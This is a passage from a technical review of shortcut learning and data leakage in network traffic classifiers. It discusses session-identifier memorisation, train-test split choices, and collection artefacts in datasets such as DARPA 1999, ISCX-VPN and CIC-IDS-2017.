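Feldman argues that memorisation is sometimes necessary. Many datasets contain rare subgroups with only one training example, and a model has to memorise that example to do well on the rest of the subgroup. In his calculation with 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. The best achievable error is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 points higher. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. Memorisation helps in this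 way only if similar examples appear later. Memorising the packet sizes of a rarely used application may help when someone uses it again, but memorising a random session number has no such benefit.

### Two causes of a misleading score

An identifier can raise the score because it appears in both the training and test sets, as in the thought experiment, or because the recording procedure ties it to the class. Suppose researchers record each of the ten classes on its own laptop, and the lookup table uses the laptop's address instead of a session number. Every flow from a laptop has the same address and class.

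| Test | Session number | Laptop address |
|---|---|---|
| Per-packet split | About 100% | 100% |
| Per-flow split | 10% | 100% |
| Per-packet split, random label for each flow | About 100% | About 15% |
| New flows from other laptops | 10% | 10% |

The per-flow split exposes the session number but not the address. Random labels do the opposite, because they leave the session-number score unchanged but break the link between address and class. Each laptop's 100 flows are then spread across all ten labels, so the table can do no better than return the most common label, which covers about 15 of them.

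A host-disjoint split would not give a usable test here. Each laptop recorded only one class, so holding out a laptop would remove its class from the training set. The researchers would have to remove the address or record each class on several machines.

DataEval's guide *Data Leakage* attributes a similar division to Kapoor and Narayanan. In their account, leakage occurs when the training and test sets are not cleanly separated, or when the test set does not come from the population the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Shared session numbers are an example of the first problem. The laptop example shows the second, because its test set represents the laboratory's ten machines and not the wider network.

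*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) provides evidence of both causes in detecting attacks on internet-connected devices. The study compared a random split of flows with a split that kept all flows from each recording in either the training set or the test set. With identifier fields removed, the random split raised attack recall, the share of attacks detected, from 79.7% to 93.7%. The gain was similar with identifier fields included, so those fields do not explain it. The paper attributes the gain to other similarities between flows from the same recording. Macro-F1 hardly changed, so a single overall score can hide the effect.

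When the features included calendar timestamps, the choice of split changed recall by less than half a point. The paper attributes this to the timestamps working as a shortcut across all the recordings, which separating the recordings did not remove.

### Why training favours identifiers

Decision trees can easily memorise identifiers. At each step, a tree chooses the field and threshold that best separate the classes, often using information gain, which is the mutual information between the result of the test and the label. A yes-or-no flag has one possible threshold, while a field with 1,000 values has 999 and so has more chances of separating the training examples by luck. *Bias in the Shadows* notes that mutual information is sensitive to the number of values a field can take and can overestimate the field's link to the label.

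A tree can also keep splitting a field with many values. If the 1,000 session numbers are sorted, neighbouring flows belong to different classes about 90% of the time, so about 900 thresholds would classify every training packet correctly. A common defence is to require a minimum number of examples in each leaf, but a minimum of 20 packets would not help here because each flow supplies about 40.

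One common explanation for shortcut learning in neural networks is *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn simple rules first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between classes. When several features predicted the label perfectly, their networks used only the simplest. On some artificial datasets, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less accurately than the others.

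This explanation fits the laptop address better than the session number. If one laptop recorded malware and another recorded ordinary traffic, a single threshold on the address separates the classes. A random session number would need hundreds of thresholds, so it is a very complex feature by this measure.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which the paper calls *availability*. In one artificial dataset, the core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models showed relatively little bias. Header fields may be highly available to traffic models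 because they usually occupy fixed positions, whereas a model has to compare several packets to learn their timing. However, the experiments used artificial data and images, so they do not establish this for traffic.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain why a network learns features shared by many examples sooner than other features. They use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network's outputs change during training. It divides learning into separate directions, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. After training time *t*, the remaining error in a direction is proportional to e<sup>−ηλt</sup>, where η is the learning rate. Large groups of similar examples produce larger eigenvalues, so the error for their shared features shrinks faster.

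These features also keep more influence after training. For a linear network and groups whose centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of a group's weight is

$$|w| = \frac{\pi m}{V + \pi m^2}$$

Here π is the group's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *V* is the average variance within groups. If *m* and *V* are both 1, a group with 45% of the data has a weight of 0.31 and a group with 5% has a weight of 0.048. The difference disappears as *V* approaches zero. Lim and colleagues found similar tendencies in ResNet-18, an image network.

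An address that appears throughout one class resembles a large group, while each session number covers only 0.1% of the packets. Under this theory, a network should therefore learn the address early and the session numbers later, if at all.

Work by Bayat and colleagues suggests how the two kinds of identifier can reinforce each other. In a simulated task, they gave a model a core feature, a stronger spurious feature that matched the label in 90% of training examples, and random features unique to each example. The model learned the spurious feature first, which left the other 10% of examples misclassified. Without the random features, it had to learn the core feature to fit those exceptions, and it then performed well on new data. When the random features were present, the model used them to memorise the exceptions, so it could fit the training data without learning the core feature. They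 proved that, with these random features and a very large training set, a linear model's predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature.

In traffic, the spurious feature might be a window size typical of one recording network, and session numbers might let the model memorise the exceptions. Session numbers could then harm the model even under a per-flow split, where they cannot raise the test score, because they reduce the pressure to learn behavioural features. The proof does not fit this case exactly, because it assumes random features that are unique to each example, whereas all packets of a flow share a session number.

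Preventing memorisation does not always solve the problem. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that suppressing memorisation pushes a network towards features shared by many examples of a class. This helps when there is enough data, but where examples are sparse, the shared features may themselves be spurious, and performance on new examples gets worse. A traffic model that can no longer memorise session numbers could therefore rely more on the laptop's address.

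Researchers usually tune a model by its score on data similar to the training data, which can also lead them to choose a model that relies more on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli studied linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, and with enough data, the model learned no spurious correlation on average. Adding a penalty often reduced the test error, but they proved that the penalty strength with the lowest error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature.

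### From a predictive field to a failing model

A field that predicts the label in the training data does not by itself show that the model will fail in use. That conclusion depends on a chain of premises, each of which can be wrong:

1. **The field predicts the label in training.** Any field with a different value for every flow will do this, even if the labels are random. The premise is easy to satisfy and provides little evidence of a meaningful link.

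2. **The model relies on the field.** It may use other fields that contain the same information. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the destination port alone, its macro-F1 on ISCX-VPN was 48.0 points lower under a per-flow split than under a per-packet split. Yet removing that port from a classifier with all the fields, and retraining it, cost only 0.1 points. Such a small loss does not clear the model of relying on identifiers, because another identifier may have replaced the port.

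3. **Relying on the field raises the test score.** This depends on the split. A random client port gives no useful information about a new flow, so under a per-flow split it is more likely to lower the score than to raise it.

4. **The link between the field and the class will break in use.** Some links last. A server may host the same application for months, and a classifier built for one office may never need to work anywhere else.

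5. **The model has learned too little else to compensate.** It may also have learned packet sizes and timing, in which case losing the identifier would do limited damage. The experiments by Shah and colleagues show why researchers can't assume this: their networks ignored useful features when a simpler one was available. Testing the model on flows whose identifiers are new, or no longer match the class, would show how much it has learned from the other features.

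## When one connection supplies both training and test packets

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on how a per-packet split affects a score. They downloaded five pre-trained models: ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba, netFound and TrafficFormer, a variant of ET-BERT with harder pre-training tasks. They also built a sixth, Pcap-Encoder, and pre-trained it to answer questions about packet headers, such as what a packet's time to live is. They then tested all six on classifying single packets. Some of the models take a whole flow as input, so the researchers filled the input with copies of the same packet, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

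The per-packet split used 80% of the packets for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The per-flow split had a ratio of 7 to 1, and the researchers then discarded training packets until every class had as many as the smallest one. This left 822 training packets for each of the 120 websites, or 98,640 in total. They did not balance the 553,994 test packets, because real traffic is not balanced.

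### Five results for one model

The researchers chose ET-BERT and the 120 websites for a closer look. They fine-tuned every weight in each of these runs:

| Split | Change to the data or model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-packet | None | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Per-packet | Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and TCP timestamps randomised in the test data only | 19.5% | 15.4% |
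| Per-packet | The same fields neutralised in training and test data | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Per-packet | No pre-training | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Per-flow | None | 28.0% | 21.5% |

The first result reproduces the published one, since Lin and colleagues had reported an F1 score of 97.4% on these websites.

The 19.5% run used the same trained model, test packets and correct answers as before, with only the session fields changed. The loss of 78 points therefore shows that the model's answers depended on those fields. It does not measure how useful the rest of the packet is, because a random sequence number can fall within another flow's range and lead the model to choose the wrong website, even when the remaining bytes would have been enough for a correct answer.

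Retraining without the session fields removes that problem, because the model can learn to use the remaining input. Accuracy recovered to 52.2%. The other 45 points came from information that ET-BERT could not find elsewhere in its input.

Without pre-training, ET-BERT's score fell by only 0.3 points, to 97.1%. Lin and colleagues had attributed the high score to pre-training on unlabelled traffic. One of their two pre-training tasks was to decide whether two pieces of traffic belonged to the same burst of packets, and matching sequence numbers might help with that. But a model can learn which number ranges belong to which website from the labelled packets alone, and this run shows that ET-BERT did not need pre-training to reach 97.1%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its pre-training is mostly useless. That goes slightly beyond what this run shows, because they did not repeat it under the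 per-flow split, where there is less to memorise and pre-training might help more.

### Why 52.2% is still above 28.0%

The scores from neutralising the session fields and from splitting by flow are 24 points apart, although the two methods should have similar effects. Neutralising hides the field values from the model, and splitting by flow ensures that the values in the test set are new to it.

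Part of the explanation is that other bytes still connect packets of the same flow. The window size can do this because it often changes little from one packet to the next, and a retransmitted packet may carry the same encrypted bytes as the original. Unless the researchers recalculated the TCP checksum, it also still depends on the numbers they replaced, although it varies too much between packets to be a reliable label. Addresses, ports, the time to live and the IP ID cannot be responsible, because ET-BERT's input leaves out the IP header and the ports. Zhao and colleagues accept that some leakage remained.

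The training data also differed. If 553,994 test packets are about an eighth of the dataset, the whole has more than 4 million packets, and an 80% training share would be around 35 times the size of the balanced training set. A model trained on 822 examples per website and tested on a different mix of websites would probably do worse even if the packets contained no identifiers. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they classified whole flows instead of packets: ET-BERT's macro-F1 was 51.5% with balanced training data and rose when they returned to an unbalanced 8:1:1 split that still kept flows together.

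The drop from 97.4% to 28.0% reflects both the loss of identifiers and the loss of training data, and the experiments do not show how much each contributed. A per-flow run with the larger, unbalanced training set would have separated the two effects. The three per-packet runs with and without session fields are better evidence of memorisation because they kept the same split and mix of websites.

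### Memorisation happened during fine-tuning

The other models followed the same pattern to different degrees. The next table gives their accuracy on the 120 websites, with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned.

| Model | Per-flow, frozen | Per-flow, fine-tuned | Per-packet, frozen | Per-packet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 10.9% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 97.4% |
| YaTC | 15.5% | 36.6% | 26.8% | 98.2% |
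| NetMamba | 8.8% | 40.7% | 13.5% | 97.4% |
| TrafficFormer | 29.7% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 86.0% |
| netFound | 1.9% | 39.9% | 10.8% | 71.0% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 71.0% | 77.3% | 85.7% | 88.6% |

Switching to the per-packet split raised ET-BERT's accuracy by less than 7 points with a frozen encoder and by 69 points with a fine-tuned one. The shared session numbers were in the data both times, but the small classifier on top of the frozen encoder could hardly use them. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole network, which made it able to use them.

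TrafficFormer gained less than ET-BERT from the per-packet split, possibly because its training procedure randomises some fields, including timestamps, to create extra examples. Pcap-Encoder gained least. The ordinary language model it was built from, when frozen, reached only 8.5% accuracy under the per-flow split, so Pcap-Encoder's pre-training clearly mattered. Its score also depended heavily on IP addresses.

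Zhao and colleagues also treated ET-BERT's encoder output for each packet as a point in space and counted how many of the packet's five nearest neighbours came from the same website. With the frozen encoder, 71% of packets had no neighbours from their own website and 4% had all five. After fine-tuning, 2% had none and 97% had all five.

The frozen encoder did poorly, but better than random placement, which would leave about 96% of packets from 120 equally common websites without a matching neighbour. The 97% figure is based on matching websites, not flows, so it could come either from a model that had learned what each website's traffic looks like or from one that had only gathered each flow's packets into a tight cluster. It confirms that fine-tuning greatly changed the encoder, but the evidence for memorised flows comes from the runs with altered session fields.

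The same effect appears in models simpler than a large neural network. A random forest trained on header fields reached 98.9% under the per-packet split, and 92.6% without IP addresses. Under the per-flow split, removing the addresses roughly halved its macro-F1. The forest could use other fields in place of the addresses when it had already seen packets from the same flow, but mostly could not when the flow was new. Zhao and colleagues name sequence and acknowledgement numbers as the main replacements, although their chart of feature importance ranks window size and time to live higher.

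*Beyond Measurement Metrics* reports a similar result for the applications in ISCX-VPN. A model built from decision trees was 93.3% accurate using only the two port numbers and the TCP sequence number, while a neural network that read the first 600 bytes of each packet, with addresses masked, reached 93.6%. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol appeared in no other application, so a combination seen in training usually identifies the application.

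### Varying how much the two sides share

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy at several levels of overlap between the training and test sets, whereas a comparison of two splits covers only two. In the test of source addresses in the previous section, complete overlap added 32 to 33 points of accuracy, or about 8 after masking. They kept the rest of the procedure fixed, so a difference in the task is unlikely to explain the gain. Part of the remaining 8 points may come from TCP sequence numbers and window sizes, which the masking left in place. Their version of ET-BERT received IP addresses as input, unlike the one Zhao and colleagues tested, so the two studies measured reliance on different fields and their figures should not be added together.

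As Yu and colleagues included more packets per flow, the gap between the per-packet and per-flow scores grew from near zero. With all packets included, it reached 17.8 points on ISCX-VPN and 4.3 points on USTC-TFC.

Those gaps are much smaller than the 69 points for ET-BERT, and the type of model may be one reason. The controlled experiments used a simple linear classifier that treats field values as words and keeps a vocabulary of 10,000 terms. It can recognise a port that repeats exactly, but a sequence number that rises with every packet looks like a new word each time. A neural network that reads the bytes can use the leading half of the number, which stays the same. Scores on USTC-TFC also can't be inflated much, because the same type of classifier reached a macro-F1 of 97.8% even when the researchers assigned whole flows to training or test at random.

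Their host-disjoint experiment tests the effect of sharing hosts, rather than flows, between the training and test sets. Each flow supplied one example, made of up to its first five packets, so no flow could appear in both sets in either condition. YaTC still lost 55 points of macro-F1 on ISCX-VPN when the machines that started the test flows were absent from training. The linear classifier lost 31 points on ISCX-VPN and 24 on USTC-TFC.

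Session numbers cannot explain these losses. A machine's address, operating system, clock and place in the network can all carry over from one of its flows to the next, as can its user's habits. The experiment removes all of these cues together, so the 55 points YaTC lost reflect their combined effect, and some of that may come from real behaviour.

Another of their experiments shows that masking and splitting can remove the same shortcuts. On the 120 websites, keeping each source address on one side of the split lowered the linear classifier's macro-F1 to 37.6%, and masking further fields then made little difference. On ISCX-VPN, where the split kept only flows together, masking hardware addresses, frame numbers, IP addresses and ports still lowered the score from 68.4% to 60.1%, because some of those values helped the classifier label packets from other flows.

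### Which split removes which identifier

A split removes an identifier as a shortcut when its test values don't match its training values, apart from coincidences such as a reused port.

| Split | Identifiers it removes | Identifiers that can still match |
|---|---|---|
| Per-packet | None | All of them |
| Per-flow | Client port, initial sequence numbers, per-connection IP ID counters, timestamps with a random offset | Addresses, uptime clocks, time to live, typical window sizes, recording date |
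| Host-disjoint | Those of the per-flow split, plus the client's address and clock | Server addresses and clocks, recording date, features of a shared network |
| Server-disjoint | Those of the per-flow split, plus the server's address and clock | Client addresses and clocks, recording date |
| Recording-disjoint | Those of the per-flow split, plus the recording's number and exact time span | Any machine or server that appears in several recordings |

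A split may not do what its name says, or may be the wrong one for the dataset. Sharma and colleagues tested their splits by training a decision tree on one identifier at a time. On their 5G recordings, the recording number alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.983 when they assigned flows at random, and exactly 0 when they kept each recording entirely in training or test. The server address remained highly informative under this stricter split, scoring 0.765 on its own, compared with 0.567 for their main model. On the traffic from the national research network, a server-disjoint split lowered the address-only score from 0.772 to 0.026.

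Splitting a dataset by flow does not remove behaviour that repeats across flows. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) examined 12 traffic datasets. In more than half of them, over 50% of the flows had an exact duplicate in the compared features, such as packet sizes and directions. Their classifier, which copied the label of the most similar training flow, came within 2.9 points of the best published models on average across 15 tasks.

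A classifier that memorizes packet sizes also resembles a lookup table, but its entries reflect what the application did rather than which connection a packet came from. Two people who open the same page may produce identical packet sizes because the application did the same thing twice, and the match will recur in live traffic. Jerabek and colleagues accept such duplicates when they would also occur in real use, but object to random splits that create more of them than a deployed classifier would encounter.

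### Whether a stricter split changes the task

Stricter splits produce lower scores, but those scores are not necessarily more accurate. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate this in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* for medical data, where several measurements may come from one patient. Little argues that when patients differ greatly, holding out all of a patient's data gives the test set a different distribution from the training set, and the model underfits because its training data lacked part of the pattern it needed. Little would prefer to find the confounding feature and fix it directly.

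Saeb and four co-authors reply that if a study recruits patients at random, a held-out patient fairly represents a future one. Varoquaux argues that the test should match the intended use, with new patients for a diagnostic tool and later measurements from the same patient for a tool that follows a known patient. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* similarly describes holding out a whole session as a way to simulate bringing the same person back on another day, which is a harder problem than predicting more of the same session.

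By this standard, the per-packet split is very difficult to defend. A deployed classifier does not normally receive packets from a connection whose other packets someone has already labelled correctly. Splitting by flow changes the task into the one the classifier will have to do. The host-disjoint split is more open to Little's objection. It suits a product that will be sold to other networks, but it may be too severe for a classifier that will only be used in one office with the same fifty laptops.

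Classifiers can still score well under a per-flow split. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models several packets from each flow, fine-tuned netFound identified the website for 90.8% of test flows, and YaTC and NetMamba did so for 77% to 78%. The single-packet scores are low largely because one encrypted packet contains so little information.

The mix of classes is a separate problem. Flows and machines vary in size, so moving whole ones between the training and test sets changes how common each class is. This can raise or lower the score. A detector that finds 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless flows has an F1 score for attacks of 0.94 if half the test flows are attacks, but 0.86 if 5% are. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, a model limited to behavioural features had a macro-F1 of 92.6% when recordings were kept apart, against 88.7% under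 the random split.

In the extreme case, a class is missing entirely from either the training set or the test set. Yu and colleagues scored all models on a common set of classes, which prevents an absent class from lowering the average but does not equalise the amount of training data. When Sharma and colleagues classified their 5G recordings by application instead of type of service, one split contained 6,000 test flows from Roblox and none in training, so no model could have scored above zero on that class.

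On the same recording-disjoint split of the 5G data where Sharma and colleagues' neural model scored 0.567 for the type of service, an ensemble of decision trees reached 0.849 using 13 summary measurements of each flow. The test set still contained patterns that carried over from training, but the neural model had failed to learn them. Testing a simple model with behavioural features is a useful check on any strict split, because if that model does well, the fall in another model's score is not just the result of an impossible test.

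Jerabek and colleagues calculated the best accuracy any model could achieve on a dataset, given that identical flows sometimes have different labels. When they split a dataset of encrypted domain-name lookups so that training and testing used different servers, instead of splitting it randomly, this ceiling only fell from 98.8% to 98.6%, but their classifier's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 79.6%. Contradictory labels therefore explain almost none of the loss. However, the high ceiling does not mean that data from the training servers was enough to recognise the new ones.

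Splitting by date also tests a classifier on real changes in the traffic. Using a month of data from the national research network, Jerabek and colleagues trained on the first week and tested on each of the following three. Accuracy in those weeks was 75.5%, 71.9% and 71.0%, compared with 79.4% for a random split. In the second week, Google had replaced the certificates for most of its services, which changed packet sizes. Sharma and colleagues found no loss from a date-ordered split of the same dataset, but they used broader classes and trained on about the first 20 days, so their training data probably included the new certificates.

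## When the recording procedure marks the class

A collection artefact is a link that the recording procedure creates between a field and the class. Such links arise when researchers record one class after another or send every attack from the same machine. A per-flow split does not remove them, but they disappear when someone else records the traffic.

### Two applications on two mornings

Suppose a researcher records a laptop's mail traffic on Monday from 9:00 to 11:00 and its video traffic on Tuesday during the same hours. The laptop starts at 8:00 on Monday and stays on. Its TCP timestamp clock counts milliseconds since startup, with no random offset. The packets it sends therefore have timestamps between 3.6 and 10.8 million in the mail flows and between 90 and 97.2 million in the video flows. The rule "below 50 million means mail" labels every flow correctly.

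| Training flows | Test flows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of both mornings | The other 20% | 100% |
| First hour of each morning | Second hour of each morning | 100% |
| All of Monday | All of Tuesday | 0%, because training contains no video |
| Both mornings | Wednesday, half mail and half video | 50% |

In the second row, each application's test flows are later than its training flows, as they would be in a fair test of future traffic. The rule still works because the two applications were recorded a whole day apart. At 9:00 on Wednesday, the clock reads 176.4 million and the rule labels everything as video. If the researcher restarts the laptop at 8:00 that day, the rule labels everything as mail.

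Random timestamp offsets would remove this clue but might leave others. A classifier could still tell the mornings apart by the capture time if the features include it. It could also use the laptop's address if the network assigned a new one overnight, or the time to live of incoming packets if the researcher worked in a different building on Tuesday.

Recording both applications every morning is better, but it doesn't work with a random split. If the researcher switches application every ten minutes, the two mornings contain 24 blocks, and a decision tree can separate the blocks with 23 timestamp thresholds. A random split puts flows from every block in both the training and test sets, so the tree still scores close to 100%. Training on Monday and testing on Tuesday prevents this, because Tuesday's timestamps are outside all of Monday's blocks. The order of the blocks should also vary, or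 a classifier given the time of day could learn that mail always comes first.

### A checksum that the network card had not filled in

Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, found a less obvious artefact in a dataset of 27 Android applications. The dataset's creators had tried to make it a demanding test, and recorded part of it a month after the rest. But all packets within a flow had the same TCP checksum, although correct checksums normally differ from one packet to the next.

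They traced the repetition to checksum offloading. Calculating a checksum for every packet takes processor time, so operating systems often leave the job to the network card. Software that records traffic on the same machine copies each outgoing packet before it reaches the card. The packet leaves the machine with a correct checksum, but the recording contains the placeholder the operating system had put in the field. On Linux, this is normally a partial sum of the two addresses, the protocol number and the length of the TCP segment.

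According to Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, the repeated values act as flow identifiers. The dataset's creators recorded the applications one after another, so ranges of these identifiers and of the TCP timestamps correspond to particular applications. However, the split kept each flow entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a value unique to one flow could not have helped classify the test flows. If the placeholder in the checksum field was a partial sum of the addresses, it would be nearly the same for two flows between the same phone and server, which would explain why the checksum still helped.

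The problem appeared when the researchers altered their later recordings to imitate a different network. They replaced the IP addresses, added random offsets to the timestamps and recalculated the checksums, which put correct values where the placeholders had been. A random forest's macro-F1 fell from 66.5% on unaltered flows to 17.3% on the altered ones. All three changes contributed to the drop, and the destination address probably mattered more than the checksum, since the researchers' pruning procedure removed two of the address's four bytes first. A classifier that relied on the placeholders would also fail if an operator recorded the same phones' traffic at a router, where the checksums are complete.

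### One hop too few in the 1999 DARPA data

Researchers have known about collection artefacts in network data for more than twenty years. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory released recordings of a simulated air force network. The recordings, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, included attacks on four machines. Eight organisations used them to test 18 intrusion detectors, and the best four detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

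Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looked at a single byte of each packet that opened a connection to the network. During a week without attacks, it noted which values of that byte occurred. Afterwards, it raised an alarm whenever it met a new value. They then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server and repeated the test. There were 177 attacks to find:

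| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Time to live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The detector used the third byte of the source address to find 45% of the attacks, a result that would have put it among the leading systems in 1999. It could not have memorised any attacks, because its training data contained none. It succeeded because the harmless traffic was far too uniform. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the two attack-free weeks, compared with 24,924 in the university's traffic.

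Attacks could be identified by their packets' time to live, which was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same IP address. Seven unrelated attacks had values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training data. KDnuggets (2007) reported that all the malicious packets had one of these two values, which goes further than the original analysis.

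Mixing in real traffic works because it adds the missing variety. A time to live of 253 is not suspicious if harmless packets also have it. The researchers tested this on LERAD, a detector that learns rules about whole connections. It detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic. The share detected for a plausible reason rose from 56% to 83%, by the researchers' own criteria, which they call somewhat subjective. Mixing could not remove artefacts in the destination address, because the real traffic came from only one server.

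### What Trustee's decision trees revealed

The DARPA detector was simple enough for its designers to know which byte it used. A neural network is harder to inspect, so Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee, a program that imitates a trained model with a small decision tree. It needs only the model's answers and a dataset, usually the training set, and works as follows:

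1. Get the model's answer for every example. These answers replace the true labels.
2. Draw a random sample, typically 30% of the examples, and train a decision tree to predict the model's answers.
3. Find the examples where the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest *fidelity*, which is its F1 score measured against the model's answers.
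5. Keep only the *k* branches that cover the most examples, so that a person can read the tree.
6. Repeat the whole process about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

An expert then checks whether the tree's rules make sense. In one case, a neural network read the first 784 bytes of each session in the ISCX-VPN dataset and told VPN traffic from other traffic with nearly perfect reported precision and recall. Trustee's tree reproduced all of the network's answers with only three tests.

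The first test was whether byte 49, counting from zero, was 17 or less. Every input began with 40 bytes of metadata from the recording file. In the non-VPN samples an Ethernet header came next, but in about 90% of the VPN samples the IP header came next. Byte 49 was therefore the protocol number in most VPN samples, either 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. In the other samples it was part of a network card's hardware address, and usually larger than 17. The Ethernet headers were probably missing because the VPN traffic was recorded on the tunnel's virtual interface, which doesn't use Ethernet.

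A tree with perfect fidelity can still use different fields from the model. When Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes that the tree used, the network's F1 score stayed at 95.5%. It fell to 85.6% when they altered bytes 32 to 63, to 73.4% for bytes 0 to 63, and to 39.8% for bytes 0 to 127. They altered only the test data, so unfamiliar values may account for part of the loss. But the metadata contained other clues, including the capture time and, in byte 23, the link type. In the two samples that the paper prints, byte 23 is 1 for the non-VPN traffic and 101 for the VPN traffic.

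Two more cases used CIC-IDS-2017, a collection of harmless traffic and 13 kinds of attack recorded in a laboratory. A system called nPrintML, which treats every header bit as a separate feature, had an F1 score of 0.999 on it. The top of its decision tree tested bits of the time to live. The harmless traffic came from machines inside the recorded network and the attacks from machines outside it, so only the attacks had passed through a router. A router lowers the time to live by one, which can change several bits at once, as when 64 (01000000 in binary) becomes 63 (00111111). The starting value also helped distinguish the attacks, because most came from Kali Linux, which starts at 64, but a distributed flood came from Windows 8.1, which starts at 128.

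Removing the time to live did not solve the problem. The researchers kept removing prominent features and retraining until only one TCP options field was left, and the F1 score was still 0.990. They then tested the original model on about 4,000 flows from their university's network, with labels from a rule-based intrusion detector. The average F1 score was 0.28, and the model recognised none of the 1,344 flows from denial-of-service attempts. The drop can't be attributed to the time to live alone, because the campus attacks differed from the laboratory ones in other ways too. For example, most port scans in the training data consisted of one packet, so the model had learned to identify scans by the lack of a second packet, but most campus scans had a second packet.

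The final CIC-IDS-2017 case shows that a behavioural feature can also be a collection artefact. Heartbleed is an attack that makes a server send back part of its memory. A random forest identified it perfectly, and Trustee's tree separated it using the largest packet from the server. Without that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because whoever recorded the attack had kept the connection open between requests. Jacobs and colleagues made 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection after the server leaked its data. The forest detected none of them, although the largest packets were about as big as before.

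Trustee's developers could only examine work with public code and data, so these models are not a random sample. In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues extended the list to nine models from eight papers, including ET-BERT and YaTC, in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* They judged none of the nine credible and traced the cause in every case to how researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the data.

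### Design flaws across intrusion datasets

Other datasets share the flaws of CIC-IDS-2017. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined seven datasets for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS) and 38 papers that used them. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) presents the work at greater length and lists six signs of poor design: too little variety, features that predict the class for reasons unrelated to the attack, unclear labels, wrong labels, attacks that failed because of a configuration mistake, and variety that comes only from network faults.

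In the 2015 dataset UNSW-NB15, the protocol and time to live alone separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. The time to live seems to reveal the operating system, and the machines under attack ran a different mix of systems from those receiving ordinary traffic. When Flood changed these fields and the round-trip time so that attack flows looked like harmless UDP traffic, every model he tested misclassified all of the attacks.

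The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 all request the same default web page. In 97% of these flows, the server's replies total within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no harmless flow has a total in that range. A random forest with only three features (two sizes and a duration) matched the 99.7% accuracy of LUCID, a neural network designed to detect these attacks.

Flood also trained a classifier on one column at a time. In Bot-IoT, a dataset of attacks on household devices, the best single column gave an F1 score between 0.98 and 1.0 for each of the four attack classes. The dataset includes running record numbers and start times, which could reveal the class if the creators recorded each attack in a block. Traffic volume could also explain the scores, because most of the attacks flood their target with traffic.

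The clearest evidence about time comes from CADE, a system that looks for flows unlike anything in its training data. Its developers trained it on harmless traffic and two kinds of attack from CIC-IDS-2018, and tested whether it noticed a third. Each attack in that dataset occupies a short period, and the features included a timestamp. An attack recorded at a time missing from the training set would therefore look new whatever it did, and so would harmless traffic from the same period. Flood repeated the experiments with and without the timestamp, using both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels and flow measurements. These are the F1 scores:

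| Unseen attack | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk (a web-server flood) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the original data, CADE clearly needed the timestamp to detect two of the attacks. On the corrected data, performance was severely degraded only for password guessing, although Flood writes that this happened in every set-up except the original one. CADE detected the other two attacks almost perfectly without the timestamp. The poor scores on the original data therefore came partly from errors in that data, and the timestamp had hidden those errors.

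### Corrected versions and current use

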